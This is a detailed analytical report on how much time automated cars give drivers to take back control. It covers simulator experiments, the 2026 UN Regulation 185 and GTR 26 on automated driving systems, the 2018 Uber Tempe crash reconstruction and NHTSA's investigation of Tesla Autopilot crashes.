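The evidence that drivers can have too little time to take over is stronger than the evidence that they can have too much. In several experiments, including the one by Gold and colleagues, drivers reacted in hurried and risky ways when time was short. Huang and Pitts suggested that drivers might mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. In a study of two-stage warnings, drivers preferred 7 seconds between the warnings, and with 9 seconds they paid more attention to their other task.

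Even in the proposed curve, safety remains high when the budget is too long, and the decline comes mostly from inefficiency and annoyance. If that is right, a regulator who is unsure should err on the side of a longer budget, because a driver given 3 seconds too many usually loses only 3 seconds of reading, while a budget 3 seconds too short may cause a crash.

### Fitting the budget to the driver

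An adaptive time budget would vary with the situation and the person. The car would predict how long the driver needs to make a first input and add a buffer, meaning time in which to carry out the manoeuvre without rushing:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to find out how long the buffer should be. They put 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 km/h until it was 7 seconds from a crash, when the driver had to take over and change lanes.

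Each person did this nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre on the road and three levels of a memory task. In the memory task, a blue box moved around a screen, and the driver pressed a button when its position matched a target or its own position one or two steps earlier, depending on the level. After each takeover, drivers rated their performance and the risk, and said how many more or fewer seconds they would have liked.

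No drivers crashed, but heavier traffic made takeovers worse on all six of the study's measures, from how hard drivers braked to how satisfied they felt. Harder memory tasks shortened the minimum time to collision and made drivers feel less safe and less satisfied, but had no significant effect on braking, steering or whether drivers thought they had enough time.

Drivers did best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after their first input. Because the time budget was always 7 seconds, these were the drivers who had responded within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have done better because they had more time left, or because they were more alert or skilful. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also could not test whether having 8 seconds left would be better still, since that exceeds the 7-second budget.

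Most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, and those with longer takeover times wanted more time. Liang and colleagues used their answers to derive a rule for how large a buffer the car should add to the predicted takeover time. The buffer is 6.35 seconds if the predicted time is under 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. A driver expected to take 5 seconds would get 10.3 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 286 metres.

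In the middle of its range, the rule oddly gives slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds gets a budget of 9.25 seconds, while one at 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. The researchers suggest that people who took over within 3 seconds had often rushed and so wanted a little more time. This is plausible, but it is a poor reason to shorten the budget for slower drivers.

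The rule reduced the average error in matching drivers' preferences by 13 per cent compared with a fixed 7 seconds. This is only modest support for adaptive budgets, because no driver experienced one and the researchers tested the rule on the same group's preferences they had used to derive it. Most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might have achieved much of the same improvement.

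### Practice, simulators and sleep

Most of these experiments give drivers more practice than they would get on the road. In the 2025 study, each driver took control nine times, and the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Eriksson and Stanton issued requests at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. An owner of a self-driving car might read for an hour before a request. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. The first takeover is therefore the most informative, and averages over repeated trials understate how long it takes.

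The experiment by Gold and colleagues has less of this problem than most, because each person took over only once in the test drive. Even there, the average wait was 14 minutes.

Mean takeover times can also leave out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues note that drivers sometimes did not react at all, and that the study's mean excluded these cases. An average for everyone who received a request would be longer, or impossible to calculate.

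It is less clear whether simulators make drivers seem faster or slower. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator may hurry less because they know they can't be hurt. To test this, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared the 26 simulator drivers with 12 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot on British motorways.

| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest takeover time | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
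| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Longest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The drivers on the road took over faster, but they were also supervising the car, had taken extra driver training for insurance purposes, and had a safety driver beside them. In the Tesla, they could take over using the brake, the steering wheel or a stalk, while drivers in the simulator had to press a button on a tablet. The comparison therefore does not show how long an unprepared driver who is reading would take to take control on a real motorway.

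Eriksson and colleagues also report strong correlations between the times in the simulator and on the road. However, they sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before comparing them, and two sorted lists almost always correlate strongly. The result suggests that the distributions have similar shapes, but it doesn't show that people who are slow in a simulator would also be slow on the road.

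Trained test drivers are even less representative. Eriksson and colleagues cite Google's figure of 0.84 seconds for its professional test drivers, from 272 events. This is close to the lowest of the four manufacturers' means that Favarò and colleagues collected. Test drivers should respond quickly because their job is to watch a prototype for mistakes, so such figures give a lower limit for an attentive expert. A rule for unsupervised cars has to work for someone who is not watching at all.

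In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers with their eyes closed needed about 1.2 seconds longer to take over, but closing one's eyes for an experiment is not the same as being asleep. Fatigue can also affect how well drivers take over. In an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues with a 5-second time budget, tired drivers braked harder and chose worse paths than alert ones.

Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from very rare cases, such as the slowest driver in 100,000. In the log-normal example above, that driver would take over after 14 seconds. A driver who is asleep might not respond even after a minute. No distribution fitted to alert volunteers can predict this, and adding a few seconds to the budget would not solve the problem. The car has to detect that the driver is unavailable and be able to stop safely. For this and other reasons, Zhang and colleagues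 decline to use their data to recommend a safe time budget.

### The case for adaptive budgets and the case for a fixed figure

Adaptive budgets are useful because no single number suits every handover. A driver holding a phone in heavy traffic needs more time than one who is watching an empty road. Tanshi and Söffker found 7 seconds suitable at speeds between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. If the car can detect that its motorway section ends in 5 kilometres, it can also give a driver who is slow to respond an extra 10 seconds with almost no drawback.

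That flexibility disappears in an emergency. Liang and colleagues accept that their approach is mainly for non-urgent situations, because a car that has just detected an obstacle cannot give the driver more time. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles, either of which would also help drivers with a fixed time budget.

An adaptive budget also depends on good prediction, and the technology is still immature. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals can detect whether a driver is physically ready. Cameras can track where the driver is looking, which Liang and colleagues call a consistently validated predictor in the text of their review but class as "emerging" in a table. They regard measures of the driver's mental state, such as heart rate, as optional because movement and other disturbances can distort the signal.

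The average error is also the wrong measure for safety. A model could predict most drivers' takeover times to within half a second and still badly underestimate those of the slowest 1 per cent, who most need extra time. A better test would be how often the car gives drivers less time than they need. The 2025 study compared the time budgets with what drivers said they would prefer, so it did not test this.

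A fixed time budget is much easier to test than an adaptive one. A technical service can trigger a transition demand, do nothing, and time how long the car waits before starting to stop. Every car of the same model should give the same result, whoever is in the driver's seat. An authority approving an adaptive system would have to evaluate its prediction model with people of different ages, habits and health, and probably repeat the evaluation after each software update.

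The difference between fixed and adaptive budgets would also matter after a crash. With a fixed budget, the data recorder can show whether the car waited for the required time. With an adaptive one, investigators would also need to know the car's predictions and the signals behind them. Liang and colleagues expect disputes in either case. If the budget was too short, the driver could blame the manufacturer. If it was long, the manufacturer could argue that the driver ignored a clear request, and the driver could reply that generous warnings encouraged complacency. They call for budgets that outsiders can audit and a standard way of interpreting the recorded data.

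The experiments support having a fixed minimum more strongly than they support any particular value. They show that 5 seconds is too short for many distracted drivers who have to avoid an obstacle, and that 7 seconds often leaves them hurried, but they don't establish that the minimum should be 10 seconds rather than 9 or 12.

A regulator can also combine the two approaches by setting a fixed minimum and letting the car add time when it predicts a slow takeover. Regulation 157 already permits this, because its 10 seconds are a minimum. The authority could check the minimum by timing it, and drivers would still get that minimum if the prediction was wrong. Drivers who are ready sooner could take over without waiting.

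## The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving systems

In June 2026, WP.29 adopted two closely matched texts on automated driving systems (ADS), UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26). Regulation 157 makes a car wait at least 10 seconds for its driver to take over, whereas the new texts require the manufacturer to show with evidence that its system can return control to a person safely, or stop safely if nobody takes over. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Regulation 185 covers passenger and goods vehicles of every size, as well as the small four-wheeled vehicles in categories L6 and L7.

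### Adopted but not yet in force

After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation should be adopted and enter into force on the same day at the end of January 2027, six months after the notification, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. If there are still 62 parties, as there were in 2024, 13 objections would block it. Even if the regulation enters into force, it will not bind a country that objected or gave notice that it would not apply it when it takes effect.

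GTR 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each member is expected to start incorporating part or all of the text into its own law, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides not to. The United States is still at an early stage. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is collecting comments from July 2026 to July 2027 on an update to its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and the human-machine interface.

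Countries still issue their own approvals for driverless cars on public roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Neither text alone allows these cars onto the road.

The drafters have also written a guidance document that explains the requirements without adding new ones. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The first applications for approval could therefore arrive about two months before the guidance is adopted.

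### Features with and without a fallback user

Regulation 185 applies its requirements to "features", meaning applications of an ADS for particular roads and conditions. A car could have one feature for motorways and another for car parks.

An ADSF-1 is a feature that relies on a fallback user. An ADSF-2 does not, although an available person may still take control. The distinction is close to the one between SAE Levels 3 and 4.

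Either kind may have to bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition". A British paper on GlobalAutoRegs lists the possible reasons: a collision, a fault, a remote command to stop, leaving the conditions the feature was designed for, or a failed handover to the fallback user. In May 2026 the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in some of the tables. The new term is more realistic because a stationary car can still be dangerous.

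The danger depends on where the car stops. Canada has proposed listing a traffic lane, a hard shoulder and a parking space as examples of resting positions. These are not equally safe on a motorway, which is why Regulation 157 requires faster cars to be able to change lanes before stopping. In July 2026, the drafters removed the choice of stopping place from their guidance on what counts as a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. They postponed deciding how to treat a stopping place that contributes to a crash before the car has moved on. For now, a car that stops as its manufacturer planned and is then hit from behind might not count as having failed to reach that condition.

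The drafters also dropped an explanation of how the two kinds of feature would differ in reaching this condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that they had not fully explored the differences and preferred not to speculate.

### How the car checks the person

In Regulation 185, every handover is a "deactivation procedure", which either the system or the user can initiate. When the system initiates it, the procedure corresponds to a transition demand.

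Before the handover, the ADS must assess whether the fallback user is available to become the driver. During the handover, it must check whether the user is "suitably engaged", which includes touching the steering wheel and looking at the right part of the surroundings.

Shortly before adoption, the gaze criterion changed from "a driving task relevant area" to "the driving task relevant area". Under the draft wording, a glance at any single area, such as the left door mirror, could have been enough. The accompanying guidance proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), divides the area into the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. The user may need to have looked at one or several of these zones, depending on the feature and the traffic.

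Including the instrument display is questionable. Under Regulation 171, a supervising driver who looks at the instrument panel counts as looking away from the road. A fallback user who has been watching a film has more to catch up on than that driver, so a look at the speedometer should count for less.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC want the engagement test to require that the user is physically in position to operate the controls, instead of requiring contact with the steering wheel. They also want it to require that the user has responded appropriately to the handover. The second change is more valuable, because someone who woke up two seconds ago can hold the wheel and look at the road. A sensible steering correction is better evidence that the person has understood the traffic, though on a straight, empty road there may be nothing to correct.

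### How many seconds the user gets

Regulation 185 appears to contain no equivalent of the 10 seconds. Its drafters refer to the "time available for transition", but neither the summaries of the text nor the proposals to amend it give a number for it. That time depends on the situation, and may be a minute before a planned motorway exit or almost nothing after a sudden fault.

The same five sponsors also say the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated deactivation begins, which leaves it unclear when the user's time starts. If a car displays "prepare to take over" 60 seconds before an exit and "take over now" 8 seconds before it, the user has either 60 seconds or 8, depending on which message counts as the start. The sponsors propose that an advance notice should not count, which would give the user 8 seconds in this example.

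Their other proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, cover much of what Regulation 157 already specifies for lane-keeping systems.

| Stage of the handover | Regulation 157 | Proposed addition to Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Visual, plus sound or a physical signal | Same, continuing until the handover is complete or the system ends it |
| Stronger warning | Within 4 s | When the user has not re-engaged within the expected time |
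| Films and games on the car's display | Stop at once | Stop at once |
| Nobody takes over | Minimum risk manoeuvre after at least 10 s | Mitigated risk condition once the available time has run out |
| Release of control | May be gradual | Must be gradual, and the system may increase its control again if the vehicle's response becomes unsafe |

The sponsors would also require an ADSF-1 to go straight to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a handover. Without this rule, a system might issue a demand to take over 2 seconds before a hazard, and the manufacturer might argue that the fallback user was in charge when the car hit it.

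These are proposals that were on the working group's agenda in Sydney in October 2026. The group's successor holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 December. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2028 as the target for intermediate draft amendments and January 2029 as the deadline for final ones, so manufacturers may be working with the current text for several years.

A fallback user may also have to deal with the police. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let an ADSF-1 respond to an officer's instructions by handing control to the user, provided it manages the situation appropriately in the meantime. The car could not ignore the officer while waiting for the user to take over.

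### Switching off, overriding and cars without pedals

The five sponsors also worry that the present text could be read to mean that the system must begin deactivation whenever the user requests it. They would let an ADSF-2 begin deactivation only if it determines that the user is available. If the user then fails to engage, the system could resume its previous operation instead of stopping, and would have to inform the user of the reason. This makes sense for a passenger who presses the wrong button, but a person with good reason to distrust the car would also depend on the car's assessment of their readiness.

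The same problem arises with the gradual release of control. If the user's steering seems unsafe, the system could take back some or all of the control. Regulation 157 already lets a system suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. The drafts of the new regulation also had a provision on suppressing the controls, and China proposed amending it in June 2025.

An occupant cannot override the driving in a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Older UN regulations assumed that every vehicle had these controls, and WP.29 considered 93 amendments to adapt existing rules to ADS. GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA* describes changes that relax the manual-control requirements in the braking regulations for vehicle categories X and Y. The steering regulation would still set a baseline of manual control for these categories and would also cover remote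 control.

Any human intervention may then come from outside the vehicle. The UK has suggested four categories of remote support:

- Remote termination disables a feature until someone lifts the order.
- Remote fleet management involves observing vehicles without driving them.
- Remote assistance provides information while the ADS continues to drive.
- Remote driving puts a person elsewhere in charge of the driving task.

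A time budget also matters for the remote driver, who has to understand the scene through a screen and a data connection. The UK suggests considering how an ADS should perform when expected remote support does not arrive, which is much the same problem as a fallback user not responding.

### A safety case instead of a number

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In March 2026, Japan's co-chair of the working group told WP.29 that the new texts rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)).

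The manufacturer first sets up a safety management system for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. It tests the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and uses the results in the safety case. The assessor reviews the safety case and can run confirmatory tests. Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must report critical occurrences and wider trends.

Under the regulation's general safety standard, the ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Proposed guidance calls for manufacturers to explain how they determined what such a driver would do.

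A manufacturer might argue that 8 seconds is enough for a handover at 120 km/h, in which time the car travels 267 metres. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the assessor would look at the scope of the tests on the fallback response. The manufacturer should explain why it chose its scenarios and justify how many it used, given the roads and uses it designed the feature for. A convincing set would include people holding phones, people in heavy traffic and tired people, since experiments suggest that these are among the conditions in which takeovers go worst.

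The assessor should also ask how many people took part. An earlier draft of the guidance referred to the number of users and to statistical methods for judging sample size, but a revision from the European Commission in April 2026 removed both.

That is a serious loss, because small tests provide little information about slow responders. If *n* people each take over once and all succeed, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

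| People tested, all successful | Failure rate the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a manufacturer tests 60 people without a failure, one user in 21 might still miss the deadline on the road. Even that figure assumes that the volunteers resemble the eventual customers and that nobody has practised.

Such a failure rate could be acceptable if the car stops safely whenever the user fails to respond. For illustration, if one handover in 20 ended in a stop, and one such stop in 10,000 led to a crash, these stops would cause one crash in every 200,000 handovers. The safety case would then depend more on the stop than on the 8 seconds, which would help manufacturers because they can simulate a car stopping far more easily than a person waking up. An assessor would need evidence for both rates, and for the handovers in which the user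 responds in time but badly.

The text of Regulation 185 may make this difficult. A British review found that some of its requirements have no matching provision on how to assess them, and that some of its assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

### The case for each approach

The best argument for a safety case is that the regulation covers a wide range of vehicles. In 10 seconds, a shuttle at 20 km/h travels 56 metres and a lorry at 80 km/h travels 222 metres, so a wait that suits one may be pointless or dangerous in the other. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports the global regulation's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements. A fixed figure also allows a manufacturer to comply without finding out whether its own users can take over in that time, whereas a safety case at least requires it to consider the question.

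Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, agrees that safety cases are useful but doubts that the comparison with a careful driver is enough without objective criteria. It warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" in which only the manufacturer decides whether the system is safe. It also wants manufacturers to report whether the system had asked the human to intervene before an incident, and how far vehicles travel with the ADS on. A count of failed handovers is a poor measure of how often they happen unless the distance is also known.

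The warning about independence applies most directly to the United States, which has no type approval. Elsewhere, an authority would examine the safety case before sale. But authorities may disagree about what evidence is sufficient, and under the 1958 Agreement a lenient decision in one country can allow sales in others. A 10-second minimum, by contrast, means the same thing in every country. The drafters have set up workshops to encourage uniform practice, the first held in October 2026, and plan to review the mutual recognition provisions.

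China's representative told GRVA that the country's national standard builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. If the fallback user of a Level 3 system does not take over, the vehicle must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes during it.

A safety case rightly focuses on whether a particular group of users can take over from a particular system. But its value depends on the evidence the assessor demands, and the draft guidance is weakest on evidence about people. Restoring the references to sample size would improve the guidance more than adding a universal minimum takeover time. For an ADSF-1 on a motorway, though, there is little reason to give up a fixed minimum that manufacturers have already shown they can meet.

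### From automated driving to assisted driving

In December 2025, Germany and the UK proposed letting an automated driving system fall back to assisted driving, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The driver would then have to supervise the car, as with a driver control assistance system (DCAS), instead of taking over all the driving.

The first version of the regulation did not settle how to handle transitions from ADS to assisted driving. In May 2026 the working group listed these transitions among the items to amend or improve, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and they are on its programme for 2026 to 2029.

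There is a reasonable safety argument for the idea. Drivers in the experiment by Merat and colleagues needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car in its lane, and continued steering support could help drivers during that time.

A switch from automated to assisted driving is dangerous because the user may not notice it. After a switch to manual driving, it soon becomes obvious if nobody is steering, but with assisted driving the car would keep to its lane as before, and a user who was still reading would feel no difference. Yet that user would have become the driver, both legally and practically, and would be responsible for spotting the hazards the system misses. Regulation 157 avoids this by forbidding an automatic switch to assisted driving.

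The eyes-off limits in Regulation 171, which allow a car 18 seconds to begin a controlled stop, would be a poor safeguard for fallback users. They apply to a driver who was supposed to be watching the road and has looked away, whereas a fallback user may not have looked at the road for half an hour.

A safer version would keep the ADS in control until the user had passed the engagement check and deliberately accepted assisted driving, for example by pressing a button on the wheel. If the user did neither in the time available, the car would go to a mitigated risk condition, as it would after any other failed handover.

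## Crashes in which a supervising driver had seconds to act

American investigators measured how long the hazard was visible before 109 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. In more than half, an attentive driver could have seen it at least 5 seconds before impact. In most of the crashes where investigators could tell what the driver did, the driver braked in the last second or not at all. A supervising driver is there to catch hazards the system does not detect, and the system cannot warn of those hazards. A driver can therefore have several seconds to act but no time budget, since a time budget starts only with a warning.

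### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

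Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with software meant to eventually drive a mapped route by itself. The software was still in development, so Uber put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene, which made her a supervising driver.

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 71 km/h | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
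| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her as an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 72 km/h | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
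| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle, in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 s | | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator starts to steer left, which disengages the software |
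| 0.7 s after impact | 60 km/h | The operator brakes |

The car first detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away, but for the next four seconds the software predicted she would stay out of the car's path. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually follow the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crossing.

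Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software held back the brakes for that second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

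After the delay, the software would brake at up to 7 m/s² if this could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the car would sound an alert and slow gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

The delay mattered, but a rough calculation suggests that the limits on braking mattered more. When the delay began, Herzberg was about 22 metres away. Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road, enough to stop it in about 21 metres. If it had begun braking that hard at once, and the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to reach full force, it would have hit her at less than 20 km/h. But the software could increase deceleration by only 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its own maximum. With those limits, the car would have hit her at roughly 50 km/h even without the delay.

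### What Uber's design expected of the operator

Uber's procedures told operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency. The software gave no alert when it began to hold back the brakes, so the design worked only if the operator had already seen the danger. When the alert did come, her time budget was 0.2 seconds, in which the car travelled less than 4 metres. She began steering 0.18 seconds after the alert but about a second after looking up, so she was probably reacting to what she saw.

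According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding. The 4 seconds start at the first radar detection, when the car was still in a bend and even a careful driver might have been looking elsewhere. The 2 seconds start when the car left the bend, 74 metres from the crash site and 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculates that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time.

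That figure seems slightly cautious. It is close to what remains after subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. Calculated by distance, the operator could have started braking about 0.7 seconds later. By either method, she would have had time to stop if she had been watching the road.

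She had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. Records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data show no interaction at the time.

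A 5-second timer like the one in Regulation 171 should have detected the operator's 26.5-second look, and that might have changed how she behaved on the second lap. It would not have helped with the final glance, because by then she was already looking up.

Uber had a camera facing the operator but seldom reviewed the recordings. Five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation less well as its failures become rarer, and concludes that Uber had not done enough to counter this.

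### Why the Volvo's own brakes did not act

The XC90 came from the factory with an AEBS that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber modified the car to switch this system off whenever the test software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brake unit also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

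Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. In many of the 17, the car slowed enough to give her time to walk clear.

The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. On this evidence, an ordinary driver-assistance feature would probably have saved Herzberg or made the impact much less severe.

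The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. Uber said it regretted the crash and pledged to "further prioritize safety", according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

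Uber resumed testing in December 2018 at no more than 40 km/h, with a second person back in the car, and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. After changing its own radar frequencies, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at these lower speeds, but it had introduced the delay for cars travelling at up to 72 km/h, so the result does not show whether false alarms would increase at that speed.

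### Autopilot: 956 crashes

Tesla's Autopilot is a supervised system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering (Autosteer). NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles at the roadside, and expanded it in June 2022 under the number EA22-002. The agency wanted to find out whether Autopilot was undermining the driver's supervision.

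Earlier findings suggested that drivers did not always lack time to act. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, NHTSA calculated that the driver should have been able to see the lorry trailer for at least 7 seconds. In 2022 it found that, in the crashes with video, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of 8 seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2022). Many drivers in the wider investigation had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but took no action to avoid the crash.

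NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the final results of a review of 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators set aside 377 because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant, or the evidence was inconclusive. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those crashes killed a total of 14 people.

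For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to work out when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard. The first two columns below are NHTSA's. The third is a calculation of how much time a driver travelling at 120 km/h would have before needing to brake for a stationary obstacle. Stopping at 8 m/s² takes 69 metres, which the car would cover in 2.1 seconds at full speed, so the time left to start braking is 2.1 seconds less than the time the hazard is visible.

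| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Time left to start braking at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 (17%) | 7.9 s or more |
| 5–10 s | 40 (37%) | 2.9–7.9 s |
| 2–5 s | 42 (39%) | Up to 2.9 s |
| Under 2 s | 8 (7%) | None |

Takeover times averaged 2.7 seconds in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, so even a distracted driver, if prompted, would typically have had time to brake in the first two groups. In the third group, an alert driver might have had time, but a distracted driver often would not have. Many of the crashes must have happened at other speeds, and slower cars need less room to stop.

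Investigators also identified how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78 per cent the driver steered that late or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing engagement, so NHTSA concluded that the requirements were too weak. The figures do not show where the drivers were looking, because a driver who is watching the hazard can also brake late or not at all.

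"Visible to an attentive driver" is also a judgement made afterwards by people who know where the hazard was. Some drivers may have seen a stopped vehicle in the distance without realising it was in their lane. This could explain a delay of a second or two, but hardly the 19 crashes in which the hazard was visible for 10 seconds or more.

### Overrides that drivers did not notice

Another 111 of the crashes began with an override the driver probably did not intend. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. Of the 55 such crashes NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the override.

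When NHTSA tested other makers' supervised systems, they suspended steering assistance while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. Autopilot instead resisted the driver's steering and then switched its steering assistance off. The agency thought this resistance and shutoff could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The shutoff also means that a driver who shifts in the seat and nudges the wheel can become solely responsible for steering without knowing it. Such a driver needs an unmistakable signal that steering assistance has stopped, and extra seconds would be of little use without one.

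### The recall and the follow-up inquiry

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot. The company accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls might sometimes be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but promised additional controls and alerts, according to Quartz.

NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024 and opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. One concern was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could later reverse it. Quartz reports that Consumer Reports criticized the more prominent warnings for drawing drivers' eyes away from the road. An on-screen warning can do that even when the driver responds to it, which is a reason to prefer sound or vibration.

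### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

A driver can watch a hazard approach and still not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments, each supervising a highly reliable automated car. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation did not avoid.

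Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limitations. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 19 to 39 per cent.

The crash rate on real roads could be higher or lower than in the experiment. People on a test track may assume that the researchers will not let them hit anything, and some may have thought a bag was not worth avoiding. But half an hour without a fault builds much less trust than months of commuting. The experiment does show that the limits of gaze monitoring can lead to crashes. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers' expectations, arguing that drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

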